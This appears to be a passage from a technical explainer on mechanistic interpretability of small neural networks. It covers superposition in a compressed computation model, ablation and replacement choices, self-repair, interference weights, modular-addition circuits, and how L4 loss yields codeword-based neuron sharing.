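The same reasoning shows how to build a full network. If all the input weights are non-negative and one feature is active with a positive value $x$, every neuron receives a non-negative number and the ReLU changes nothing. The output is then $x$ times one column of $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, and the label is $x$ times the same column of $I+M$. So $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ should be as close as possible to $I+M$. With 50 neurons, however, the rank of $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ is at most 50.

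Finding such weights is a known problem called semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, or semi-NMF. Ordinary non-negative factorisation approximates a matrix by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries. Semi-NMF, one of the variations presented in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008), requires only one factor to be non-negative. It suits this task because $M$ has entries of both signs and the output weights can be negative.

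Bhagat and colleagues tried semi-NMF because the trained input weights were mostly non-negative. They used the non-negative factor as $W_{\text{in}}$ and the other factor as $W_{\text{out}}$. Without any training on the task, this network had a loss below the naive value of 0.0833 over a range of $\sigma$, and its loss curve was similar in shape to the trained network's.

The 2026 paper gives $M$ as the matrix they factorised, while the 2025 post gives $M$ in one place and $M$ plus the identity in another. If they used the factors directly as weights, they must have factorised $M$ plus the identity, because factors of $M$ alone leave out most of the ReLU term and would give a loss of at least about 0.15.

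The factorised network only partly matched the trained one. Its loss was higher, and it beat the naive baseline over a narrower range of $\sigma$. Its weights were less sparse than the trained network's, which had a few large entries in both matrices. Its product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ was also related to $M$ in a completely different way from the trained network's. The team concluded that they had not fully reverse-engineered the model.

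### How much of the gap the account can explain

For very sparse inputs, the loss per feature of any network with non-negative input weights is

$$\frac{\|I+M-W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|M\|^2}{600},$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term comes from positive inputs. The second comes from negative ones, for which all the neurons are off and the network misses the mixing entirely. This formula is not in the papers either, but it shows how well the recipe could work at best. The table compares that limit with two figures from the removal experiments, all for a symmetric random $M$.

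| $\sigma$ | Naive network with adjusted outputs | Best network with non-negative input weights | Floor for any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 0.02 | 0.093 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| 0.032 | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.054 |

The third column assumes the best possible product of rank 50, which a non-negative $W_{\text{in}}$ may not quite allow. This restriction adds at most about 0.002 to the loss, because Gillis (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that the best semi-NMF always has a smaller error than the best unrestricted approximation of one rank lower.

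The limit is lowest at $\sigma = 0.028$, close to the value of about 0.03 where the trained networks did best. This supports the idea that the trained network works largely like a factorisation of $I+M$. The limit rises above 0.0833 again when $\sigma$ is about 0.057, because the loss from missing the negative inputs grows with the square of $\sigma$. A factorised network should therefore have a narrower useful range of $\sigma$ than a network that can also use negative input weights, as the team found.

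With the embedding's own matrix, the limit is about 0.065, slightly above the trained network's loss of about 0.06. The difference may come from the trained network's few negative input weights, which let a neuron respond to a negative feature. It could also come from rounding in the published figure or from the calculation's assumption that only one feature is active at a time. One could check by setting a single input to −1. A network with no negative input weights then outputs all zeros, whereas the label is the corresponding column of $M$ with its signs reversed.

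The account could still be right even if a factorised network's loss is well above the limit, because the algorithm may not have found the best factorisation. Gillis also proved that finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The factorisation does not explain why the weights are sparse. Many pairs of factors have the same product, because one can recombine the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and reverse the change in $W_{\text{out}}$. As long as $W_{\text{in}}$ stays non-negative, all these networks give identical outputs whenever the active features are positive. They differ only when positive and negative features are active together and partly cancel inside a neuron, which happens in about 15% of samples at $p = 0.01$. Training may favour sparse weights because they reduce the number of features that share each neuron.

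### Two hand-built networks for recognising names

Building a network by hand can also reveal a mechanism that nobody had considered. In 2026, two researchers studied a network that recognises the names of eight famous athletes. The network takes one of eight first names and one of eight last names as input, and outputs whether they belong to the same person.

The first step was to design a network of six neurons that computes in superposition. Each neuron covers four athletes. It adds 1 for any of their first names and 1 for any of their last names, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only when both names come from its group. Each athlete belongs to exactly three groups, and no two athletes belong to the same three. "Peyton Manning" therefore activates three neurons, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only two. The output adds up the neurons and subtracts 2.5, so three active neurons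 give 0.5 (famous) and two give −0.5 (not famous). The number of neurons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, and 12 neurons are enough for 64 people.

The researchers then trained a six-neuron network on the same task to see whether it worked like the hand-built one. A couple of neurons did add up evidence for famous pairs, as in the design. Others worked in twos to suppress wrong combinations, using a method the researchers had not expected.

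In this second method, each first name has a score and the matching last name has the opposite score. Peyton is +2 and Manning is −2, so they sum to 0. Peyton and Ruth, at +2 and −1, sum to 1. One neuron computes the ReLU of the sum and the other computes the ReLU of its negative, so any nonzero sum activates one of them and counts against the pair.

The researchers isolated this method in a second hand-built network. It needs only two neurons for any number of people, as long as no name appears in more than one pair. It reduces every input to a position on a line, so it does not use superposition. Training a two-neuron network with a variant of the ReLU that lets some negative signal through reliably produced this solution from negative starting scores. Otherwise, extra help was needed during training to produce it.

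The first design was sufficient to solve the task, but testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the second method. The researchers had initially assumed that superposition was the only mechanism.

### Judging whether two networks match

Equal loss is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, as Linda and Phil's tied encodings showed. The two name networks also tie, since both classify every pair correctly. A large difference in loss is more informative because it shows that some part of the account is missing or wrong.

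A hand-built network is more convincing if it has few adjustable numbers, because with enough of them one could copy the trained weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later described a related network that has just three adjustable numbers, given a pattern of which neurons serve which features.

Matching weights are stronger evidence than matching losses, provided that the comparison ignores weight differences that don't affect the network's outputs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the outputs, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. After correcting for these differences, one can compare how many neurons serve each feature and how sparse the weights are. The factorised network clearly differs from the trained one in sparsity.

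Networks that agree on all the usual inputs can differ when the inputs are changed. Given no name, the first of the name networks outputs "not famous" because none of its neurons is active, while the second outputs "famous" because it treats an absence of activity as a match. For the compressed computation model, a useful test would combine one positive and one negative feature, because factorised networks with the same product can differ on such inputs.

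Errors are informative for the same reason. A little noise in the weights should make the first of the name networks start by confusing people who share two of their three neurons, and the second start by confusing people with neighbouring scores. In the compressed computation model, the random entries of $M$ make some features harder to handle than others, so a hand-built network based on the same $M$ should do worst on the same features as the trained one.

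A hand-built network that matches one trained network may not match others. According to a research summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, small changes in architecture can lead to sharply different algorithms for the same task. The comparison should therefore include networks trained from several starting points and, where possible, networks of several sizes.

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation should let a researcher estimate a network's performance from its structure as accurately as running it on random samples would with the same amount of computing. *AlgZoo* says that meeting this standard would be a major breakthrough for a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number in a sequence. The compressed computation model has 10,000 trainable weights even in its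 simplified form, though its regular task may make it easier to explain than its size suggests.

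## Removing a part of the trained network instead of a term in its task

A more direct test than building a network by hand is to remove part of the trained network, leave the rest unchanged and measure the loss again. This is what ablation usually means in research on larger networks. Retraining without $M$ shows whether a network can gain the advantage without it, while ablation shows whether the trained network depends on the part removed.

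### When the two answers differ

The two questions have opposite answers for the paired network from the clean task. Each neuron in this network computes ReLU($x_1+x_2$) and sends half of the result to each of two outputs, for a loss per feature of about 0.083. If we cut the input connection from the second feature of every pair and change nothing else, the neurons respond only to the first feature but still send half of the result to the wrong output. The loss rises to 0.125, so the network depends on those connections. But if we retrain the output weights with the connections still missing, each neuron can send its full value to the first feature's output. The loss then returns to 0.083, which shows that the task doesn't require the connections.

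Something similar happens in modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Setting the outputs of its attention heads to zero raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 24.3, well above the 4.73 that results from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Yet transformers trained with constant attention also learned this kind of task in *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

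The two experiments remove slightly different things. Attention carries the two input numbers to the position where the network gives its answer. Setting the heads to zero cuts this path. Constant attention still delivers an average of the two numbers, so it removes only the network's ability to vary its attention with the input. A fair comparison would fix the attention at a constant in the trained network.

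Conversely, training can need something that the finished network does not use. Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, and it plays no part in running the network afterwards.

### The modular-addition network

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30% of all pairs of numbers and concluded that it adds them by rotating around circles:

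1. The embedding turns each number $a$ into the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, for a few frequencies $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these coordinates into $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ and add up the results for all the frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct.

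With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, which scores 1. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At $k = 35$, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the right answer. The main network used five key frequencies, $k = 14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, and separately removed only the key frequencies. They did both for the final outputs and for the neurons' activity, where ten directions carry the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies.

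| What the main network kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| Only the key frequencies in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
| Only the ten key directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Everything in the neurons' activity except those ten directions | 5.27 |

Four more networks, trained from different seeds, gave similar results. Removing the key frequencies from their outputs raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it to about 0.00000006.

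Each removal rules out a possibility that the other leaves open. Keeping only the key frequencies shows that they are sufficient, but the network might contain a second mechanism that works equally well alone. Removing the key frequencies rules that out, because a second mechanism would have kept the loss low. On its own, the high loss after this removal could also mean that the key frequencies are only one of several parts the network needs, but the low loss with the key frequencies alone rules this out for the outputs.

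Removing the other frequencies cut the loss by 70%, but the absolute gain is tiny because the network was already almost perfect. A loss of 5.27 is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess, so some of the damage comes from the remaining activity, which favours wrong answers.

Repeating the removals during training showed when the network began to depend on the mechanism. The network had memorised its training examples by about epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs, removing the key frequencies hurt its performance on those examples more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was therefore already using the trigonometric method on memorised examples well before it suddenly began to get new ones right.

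### How later work revised the account

*A Toy Model of Universality*, also from 2023, extended this analysis from modular addition to other group operations. Zhong and colleagues found another way that networks can solve modular addition. They called it the Pizza, and gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described.

In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle. The direction of their midpoint from the centre gives the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the points are. When the points are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so the network cannot get the sum from it. The score for the correct answer should therefore depend on $a-b$, unlike in the Clock method.

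The constant-attention networks showed this dependence. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in such a network's embedding, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because different circles fail on different pairs of numbers.

Removing frequencies could not have distinguished the two methods, since both depend on a small set of frequencies. The embedding contained three further circles that contributed little to the answers and reached only 16.7% accuracy by themselves. Zhong and colleagues suggested that these circles formed early in training to compensate for weaknesses in the main ones, and later came to matter much less. A regular pattern in the weights therefore does not by itself show that the finished network uses it.

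Neither account explained how the neurons carry out their step. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks. Each neuron applies a ReLU to a cosine with its own phase $\phi$, a shift along the wave, and writes to the outputs with a phase of $2\phi$. The phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

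$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle of the area under the curve. This let Yip and colleagues prove limits on the neurons' error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of numbers. They also explained why some supposed Pizza networks have outputs more like the Clock's. These networks also use twice each key frequency, which compensates where the Pizza method fails.

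*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both methods more generally, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the frequencies picks out one of them. The original ablations established which frequencies the network needs but not the exact operation it performs on them, so they are compatible with all these descriptions.

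### What to put in place of the removed part

Later parts of a network still need an input after an ablation, so the researcher has to replace the removed part's output. Common replacements are zero, the part's mean output, its output on another input chosen at random (resampling), and a constant optimised to do the least damage.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a network's output is $|A-5|+B$. Part $A$ is either 4 or 6 and part $B$ is either −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Because $|A-5|$ is always 1, switching $A$ between its two values doesn't change the output. The table gives the mean squared change in the output after replacing one part.

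| Replacement | Damage from replacing $A$ | Damage from replacing $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 16 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampling | 0 | 2 |
| Best constant | 0 | 1 |

Replacing $A$ or $B$ with zero makes $A$ look 16 times as important as $B$. Replacing each with its mean makes them look equally important, and resampling or using the best constant makes only $B$ look important. The output needs no information from $A$, but $A$ never equals 0 or its mean, 5, so substituting either value causes errors that don't come from losing information. Resampling exaggerates the importance of $B$, because half the time it supplies the opposite of the correct value.

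Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information about the current input "deletion", and the damage from false or inconsistent information "spoofing". They recommend replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, because it minimises spoofing. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less, since the average damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from different constants.

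The test used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 18% as much as resampling it and 33% as much as using its mean. Most of the damage from zeros therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

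Other work has reached similar conclusions about zeros. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation was too aggressive, so a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with means to check that the findings do not depend on using zeros. The choice between zeros and means sometimes matters little. When Nanda and colleagues removed the path that bypasses the neurons in their network, accuracy was unchanged with either.

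A more targeted replacement is the part's output on a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with other names. This avoids many inconsistencies, but the replacement still carries information about the rest of the sentence, and suitable pairs are not always available. Li and Janson found that replacing outputs with the best constant gave nearly the same ranking of components as this method, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeros.

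An optimised constant is a small step towards retraining, because one value adapts while all the weights stay fixed. It is better suited to measuring how much the network needs the information in a part than to predicting what would happen if the part stopped working.

### Self-repair

Ablating part of a network can change the output very little even if that part contributed to it, because later parts can compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a later head also adds 1, but adds 2 when the earlier head is missing. The total score is 2 with or without the earlier head, so the ablation does not reveal its contribution.

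To detect whether later parts compensate for the removal, researchers measure two effects. The total effect is the change in the output when later parts can react to the removal. Here it is zero. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds later parts at their normal outputs, and here it is a fall of 1. If both effects are near zero, the part is more likely to be redundant on the inputs tested.

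*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, compensates when a single attention head is resampled. On the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, later parts of the model compensated for many of the heads in the later layers, but incompletely, usually leaving a small change in the output.

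Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Two later heads normally lower the copied name's score. When the first three heads are removed, the later two have less to suppress, so they lower the score less. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair, and other heads compensated differently.

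Evidence suggests that self-repair varies between kinds of network. In 2026, researchers removed one layer at a time from four tabular foundation models, which are transformers that predict missing labels in a table from labelled examples, and tested them on 15 datasets. Depending on the model, later layers cancelled the direct effect of the removal in 0% to 11% of cases, and the removed layer had little effect, direct or otherwise, in 16% to 78%. In these models, a harmless removal more often indicated redundancy than self-repair.

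The compressed computation model cannot repair itself in this way, because its 50 neurons run in parallel and none receives another's output. Braun and colleagues' two-layer version could, because its second layer receives the first layer's output. In the modular-addition network, the frequencies were removed from the final outputs, so no later part could compensate, and self-repair cannot have affected that result.

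### Changing the output and lowering the loss

A part can have a large effect on a network's output without improving it. In the earlier example of two features sharing one neuron on mixed labels, the input (1, 0) has the label (1, 0.2), but the network outputs (0.6, 0.6), for a squared error of 0.32. Removing only the first feature's effect on the second output would reduce the error to 0.20, so this effect is harmful.

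No single weight produces only that effect. Deleting the neuron's connection to the second output would remove the harmful effect, but it would also stop the second feature from reaching its own output. The average error over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would therefore rise from 0.32 to 0.68.

Researchers at Anthropic call such effects interference weights. They study these effects through virtual weights, which describe the direct effect of one unit on another and are computed by multiplying the matrices that connect the two. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrated interference weights in toy models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret,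 plus a correction for the remaining error. This gave about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

They measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much removing a weight would change the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much removing it raises the average loss, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

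In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict a final "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the outputs favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight can only make predictions worse. But other paths usually outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place.

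The wider measurements gave a mixed picture:

- In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect at all.
- Among the most effective weights, almost all were helpful. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together.
- The helpful weights in the sample had about 13 times as much total effect on the loss as the harmful ones.
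- Removing the least effective 70% of all the virtual weights raised the test loss by about 0.01 nats, the unit of this loss, from a starting value of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

Even after 85% of the virtual weights are removed, about 50 million remain, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues concluded that filtering weights would not by itself make the model simple enough to read, and that choosing better units was more promising. Measuring how much a weight helps also takes a lot of computation. A weight often helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they averaged its effect over a billion tokens. They removed the sampled weights one at a time, so the sum of the effects may not match the effect of removing many weights together.

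In a note they describe as preliminary, Olah and colleagues suggest a clue that takes less work to get. They trained a network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, then trained it again from another seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Measuring helpfulness in the compressed computation model would take little compute, because there are only 10,000 pairs of features and outputs. If one feature is active with a positive value and affects another feature's output with strength $v$, the effect lowers the squared error only when $v$ lies between zero and twice the matching entry of $M$. On clean labels that entry is zero, so every such effect raises the error. Measuring the same trained weights against both sets of labels would show which connections between features are useful only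 because of the mixing term.

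## Changing the loss so that the mechanism survives without the term

Without the mixing term, networks trained on squared error end up at the naive loss, and the floor is only slightly lower. This doesn't show whether 50 neurons can learn to share the work of computing 100 ReLUs when the training objective rewards sharing. In a July 2026 preprint, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported that the neurons can do so when trained with clean labels on L4 loss, the mean fourth power of the error.

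Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers behind the original model, suggested changing the loss. In a comment on Bhagat and colleagues' post, he wrote that their results made him think computation in superposition was unlikely to arise in this kind of set-up. A network that computes in superposition mainly has to keep its worst errors small. It "does lots of things, but it does them all with low precision", whereas squared error on many continuous labels rewards precision. He suggested three possible changes: more discrete labels, a loss that gives outlying errors more weight, or a computation in several steps whose later steps use many rough intermediate results. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried the second.

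### Squared error is neutral about sharing neurons

Linda and Phil began their work on squared error because of a failed experiment. Linda was training networks to represent more tiny circuits than they had neurons, and had added noise to the inputs. She expected a compromise, since using fewer neurons per circuit would let less noise through but using several would make the circuits easier to tell apart. Instead, the networks used almost as few neurons per circuit as possible. Linda and Phil attribute this to squared error not rewarding superposition, which lets any other pressure in the experiment decide the outcome.

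In their small linear networks, where squared error had produced no clear pattern, the other three losses did not all produce superposition either:

- L4 loss kept the features' directions apart. It treated positive and negative overlaps alike, as one would expect from an even power.
- Cross-entropy gave perhaps the clearest superposition, but it only applies when exactly one feature is active.
- Binary cross-entropy, which scores each output as a separate yes-or-no answer, spread out three features well. With more features, the networks represented two of them and ignored the rest.

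With five features and two active at once, the results were irregular for all four losses.

Their mathematics is exact only when one feature is active at a time. For other cases, they note that their losses for networks with dedicated neurons are approximate, that they use random directions as a stand-in for good superposition although they found better arrangements in small cases, and that they did not study samples with a varying number of active features. They also doubt that all encodings have exactly the same loss when several features are active.

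The floor argument fills much of this gap. If exactly $z$ out of $T$ features are on, each with the value 1, no encoding with a linear readout can improve on dedicated neurons by more than a fraction

$$\frac{z-1}{T-1}$$

of their squared error. For two active features out of 100, this is about 1%. For two out of five it is 25%, so squared error may not be neutral in Linda and Phil's smallest networks with two active features.

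The result depends on the readout being linear. The well-known pentagon of five features in two dimensions also came from training on squared error, but that network applies a ReLU to its outputs. The ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so the outputs are not confined to a two-dimensional space and the floor does not apply. The compressed computation model has no ReLU after its output weights.

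### Why a fourth power favours even errors

Two features and one neuron are enough to show the difference between the losses. Suppose exactly one feature is active, with value 1, and each feature is equally likely to be active. A dedicated neuron serves only the first feature. A shared neuron computes ReLU($x_1+x_2$) and sends half of the result to each output.

| Design | Errors if feature 1 is active | Errors if feature 2 is active | Average squared error | Average fourth-power error |
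|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neuron | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shared neuron | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The loss here sums the errors over the two outputs. With a general exponent $q$, the dedicated neuron still has a loss of 1/2, while the shared one has a loss of $2^{1-q}$. The two losses are equal for squared error ($q=2$). Sharing gives the higher loss for every exponent below 2 and the lower loss for every exponent above it, so the exponent 4 has no special role.

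The shared neuron in this example cannot distinguish its two features, so a preference for evenly spread errors does not by itself produce a useful computation. A network with more neurons can do much better by spreading the leakage thinly. One leak of 0.5 adds as much loss as 625 leaks of 0.1 when errors are raised to the fourth power, but only as much as 25 when they are squared.

### What the network learned

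The plain network with 50 neurons and clean labels computes all 100 features about equally well when trained on L4 loss. The coefficient of variation of the error across features is 0.031, compared with 0.999 for squared error. For the other exponents above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried (2.5, 3, 6 and 8), it is between 0.028 and 0.046.

The input weights fall into two groups. Most are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. Each feature has large weights to only five to seven neurons, which make up its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

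When a single feature is active with the value 1, the network works as follows:

1. The neurons in the feature's codeword receive about 0.34 each. All the others receive a small negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero.
2. The output weights read the pattern of active neurons and produce a value of about 0.81 on the feature's own output.
3. The other outputs pick up small errors, because some of their neurons are active too.

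If the feature is negative instead, its codeword neurons stay off. The small negative weights then switch on the other neurons very weakly, so the output stays near zero, as the ReLU requires.

The trained output weights are nearly proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 would mean exactly proportional. A pseudoinverse is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none, such as one that maps 100 numbers to 50. Because codewords overlap little, the network decodes each feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

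A codeword of five neurons has two advantages over a single neuron. First, there are more than two million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, so every feature can have its own combination. Second, sharing neurons does less damage. Based on the published figures, two codewords share just over half a neuron on average. If a positive and a negative feature share one neuron, they partly cancel there, but the positive feature keeps its other four to six neurons.

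Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see the solution as an empirical example of the random sparse codes in Hänni and colleagues' theory. They call the match only suggestive, because the theory concerns the logical AND of yes-or-no features, while their network computes ReLUs of continuous features.

### Four checks on the explanation

In the first check, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produces and placed them on the neurons of another, for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The second feature then had the largest output in 100% of cases. The set of active neurons therefore identifies the feature, regardless of their exact activations. The check does not test whether the value of the largest output is right. A network that only pairs up its features would fail the check, because two features on the same neuron have the same codeword.

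The second check replaces all the weights with values built from three numbers and the trained network's codewords, which amount to 5,000 yes-or-no entries copied from the trained weights. Every input weight inside a codeword gets the first number, every input weight outside gets the second, and the third scales a pseudoinverse that serves as the output weights. With the best choice of the three numbers, the L4 loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network.

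The third check removes this dependence by using designed codes with five neurons per feature. Some codes were random, and others were biregular, meaning that every codeword has the same length and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested both kinds as generated, and again after reducing the overlaps. They reduced the overlaps by repeatedly picking two features and exchanging one neuron between their codewords, keeping the exchange if the sum of the squared overlaps did not rise. They ran 800,000 of these steps per code.

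| Codewords | Input weights | Output weights | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Biregular | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Biregular, overlaps reduced | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| From the trained network | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
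| From the trained network | Two values | Trained | 1.06 |
| From the trained network | All free | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |

The best of the designed codes does as well as the codewords the network learned, so the particular codewords seem to matter little. Small, even overlaps between them matter more. This result is stronger evidence than the second check because a designer can produce the code from a recipe without looking at the trained weights.

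Ratios of L4 losses look larger than the differences in error they reflect, because the loss uses fourth powers. The fourth root of the loss gives a typical error size, so a loss ratio of 1.13 means errors about 3% larger, and 1.90 means about 17% larger. The naive network's L4 loss is about 28 times the trained network's, so its errors are about 2.3 times as large.

The fourth check restored the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, still without the residual connection. The coefficient of variation was again 0.031, the codewords again had five to seven neurons, and the three-number description again reached 1.13 times the trained loss. The activation swap succeeded in 99.9% of cases. Replacing the transposed embedding at the output with an exact pseudoinverse removes the remaining cross-talk between the random directions, and this changed the L4 loss by less than 1%. The result therefore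 does not depend on the embedding that produced the mixing term in 2025.

### "Far below the baselines" in which measure?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say the trained networks' errors are far below the baselines, but the chart that shows this leaves out interference on inactive outputs. The floor rules out any such reduction in total squared error.

The published slope of 0.81 makes it possible to estimate how the total squared error compares. This calculation is not in the paper.

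1. When one feature is active and positive, the outputs equal its value times one column of a fixed 100 × 100 matrix, $R$. The signal passes through 50 neurons, so the rank of $R$ is at most 50.
2. The diagonal entries of $R$ average 0.81, so they add up to 81. A matrix of rank 50 with this sum on its diagonal must have squared entries that add up to at least $81^2/50$, or about 131.
3. The total squared error over the 100 features is therefore at least $100 - 2\times 81 + 131 = 69$. The naive network's is 50.

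On samples with one active feature, the L4-trained network thus has a squared error of at least 0.115 per feature, which is at least 38% higher than the naive network's 0.083.

The table gives three scores for a single active feature with value 1, averaged over the features. The figures for the L4-trained network are lower bounds, except in the first column.

| Network | Squared error on the active output | Squared error on all outputs | Fourth-power error on all outputs |
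|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Features in pairs, one neuron each pair | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| L4-trained, slope 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.006 |
| The same, with outputs scaled down to a slope of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.063 |

The L4-trained network looks excellent in the first column, which is close to what the chart measures, because about 95% of its squared error falls on outputs that should be zero. Each of these outputs is off by only about 0.08, but there are 99 of them.

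The last row shows that squared error depends little on shared neurons. Multiplying all the output weights by about 0.62 would lower the squared error to roughly the naive level without changing any codeword. If the L4-trained network were fine-tuned on squared error, most of the initial improvement could come from shrinking these weights.

The L4 comparison covers all the outputs, so by that measure the trained network is better on the clean task. How much better depends on the baseline. In the paper, the loss is 28 times the trained network's for a naive network, 26 times for a naive network with an offset, and 56 times for a random network. The random network is a very weak baseline, because a network that always returns zero would score about the same.

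A harder test is to compare the trained network with one that pairs the features. The paired network cannot distinguish the two features in a pair, yet its L4 loss is about a quarter of the naive L4 loss and its coefficient of variation is close to zero. The trained network's low coefficient of variation is therefore not enough to show that its code is useful. The trained network also passes this test, with an L4 loss about a seventh of the paired network's.

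In the paper's own results, random codewords with no training except the choice of three numbers have 1.90 times the loss of the trained network. That is still about one fifteenth of the naive network's loss. Most of the advantage therefore comes from giving every feature its own small set of neurons, and training improves only moderately on a random choice of sets.

### A floor for the L4 loss

A lower bound on L4 loss shows how good the trained network could have been. The argument above extends to fourth powers for samples with one active feature. Suppose that each feature's own output has slope $g$. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the squares of its 99 leaks must add up to at least $g^2$ on average. The sum of their fourth powers is smallest when all the leaks are equal, which gives

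$$(1-g)^4+\frac{g^4}{99}.$$

The first term is the shortfall on the active output and the second is the leakage. The best slope is

$$g=\frac{1}{1+99^{-1/3}}\approx 0.82,$$

where the sum is about 0.0056. Letting the slopes differ between features does not lower it. No network of this size can therefore have an L4 loss less than about 1/89 of the naive network's when features come one at a time.

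The trained network's slope of 0.81 is very close to this optimum. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain the shortfall as a response to interference, since shrinking the active output also shrinks the leaks. The calculation supports this explanation and gives the right size for the shortfall. It also predicts that the slope should rise with the exponent, from 0.5 for squared error to about 0.76 for third powers, 0.86 for sixth and 0.88 for eighth. Anyone who has the trained networks could test this quickly.

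The network's measured advantage is a factor of 28 instead of 89. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the training samples have two active features on average and leaks from different features add up. The leaks from real codewords also cannot all be equal.

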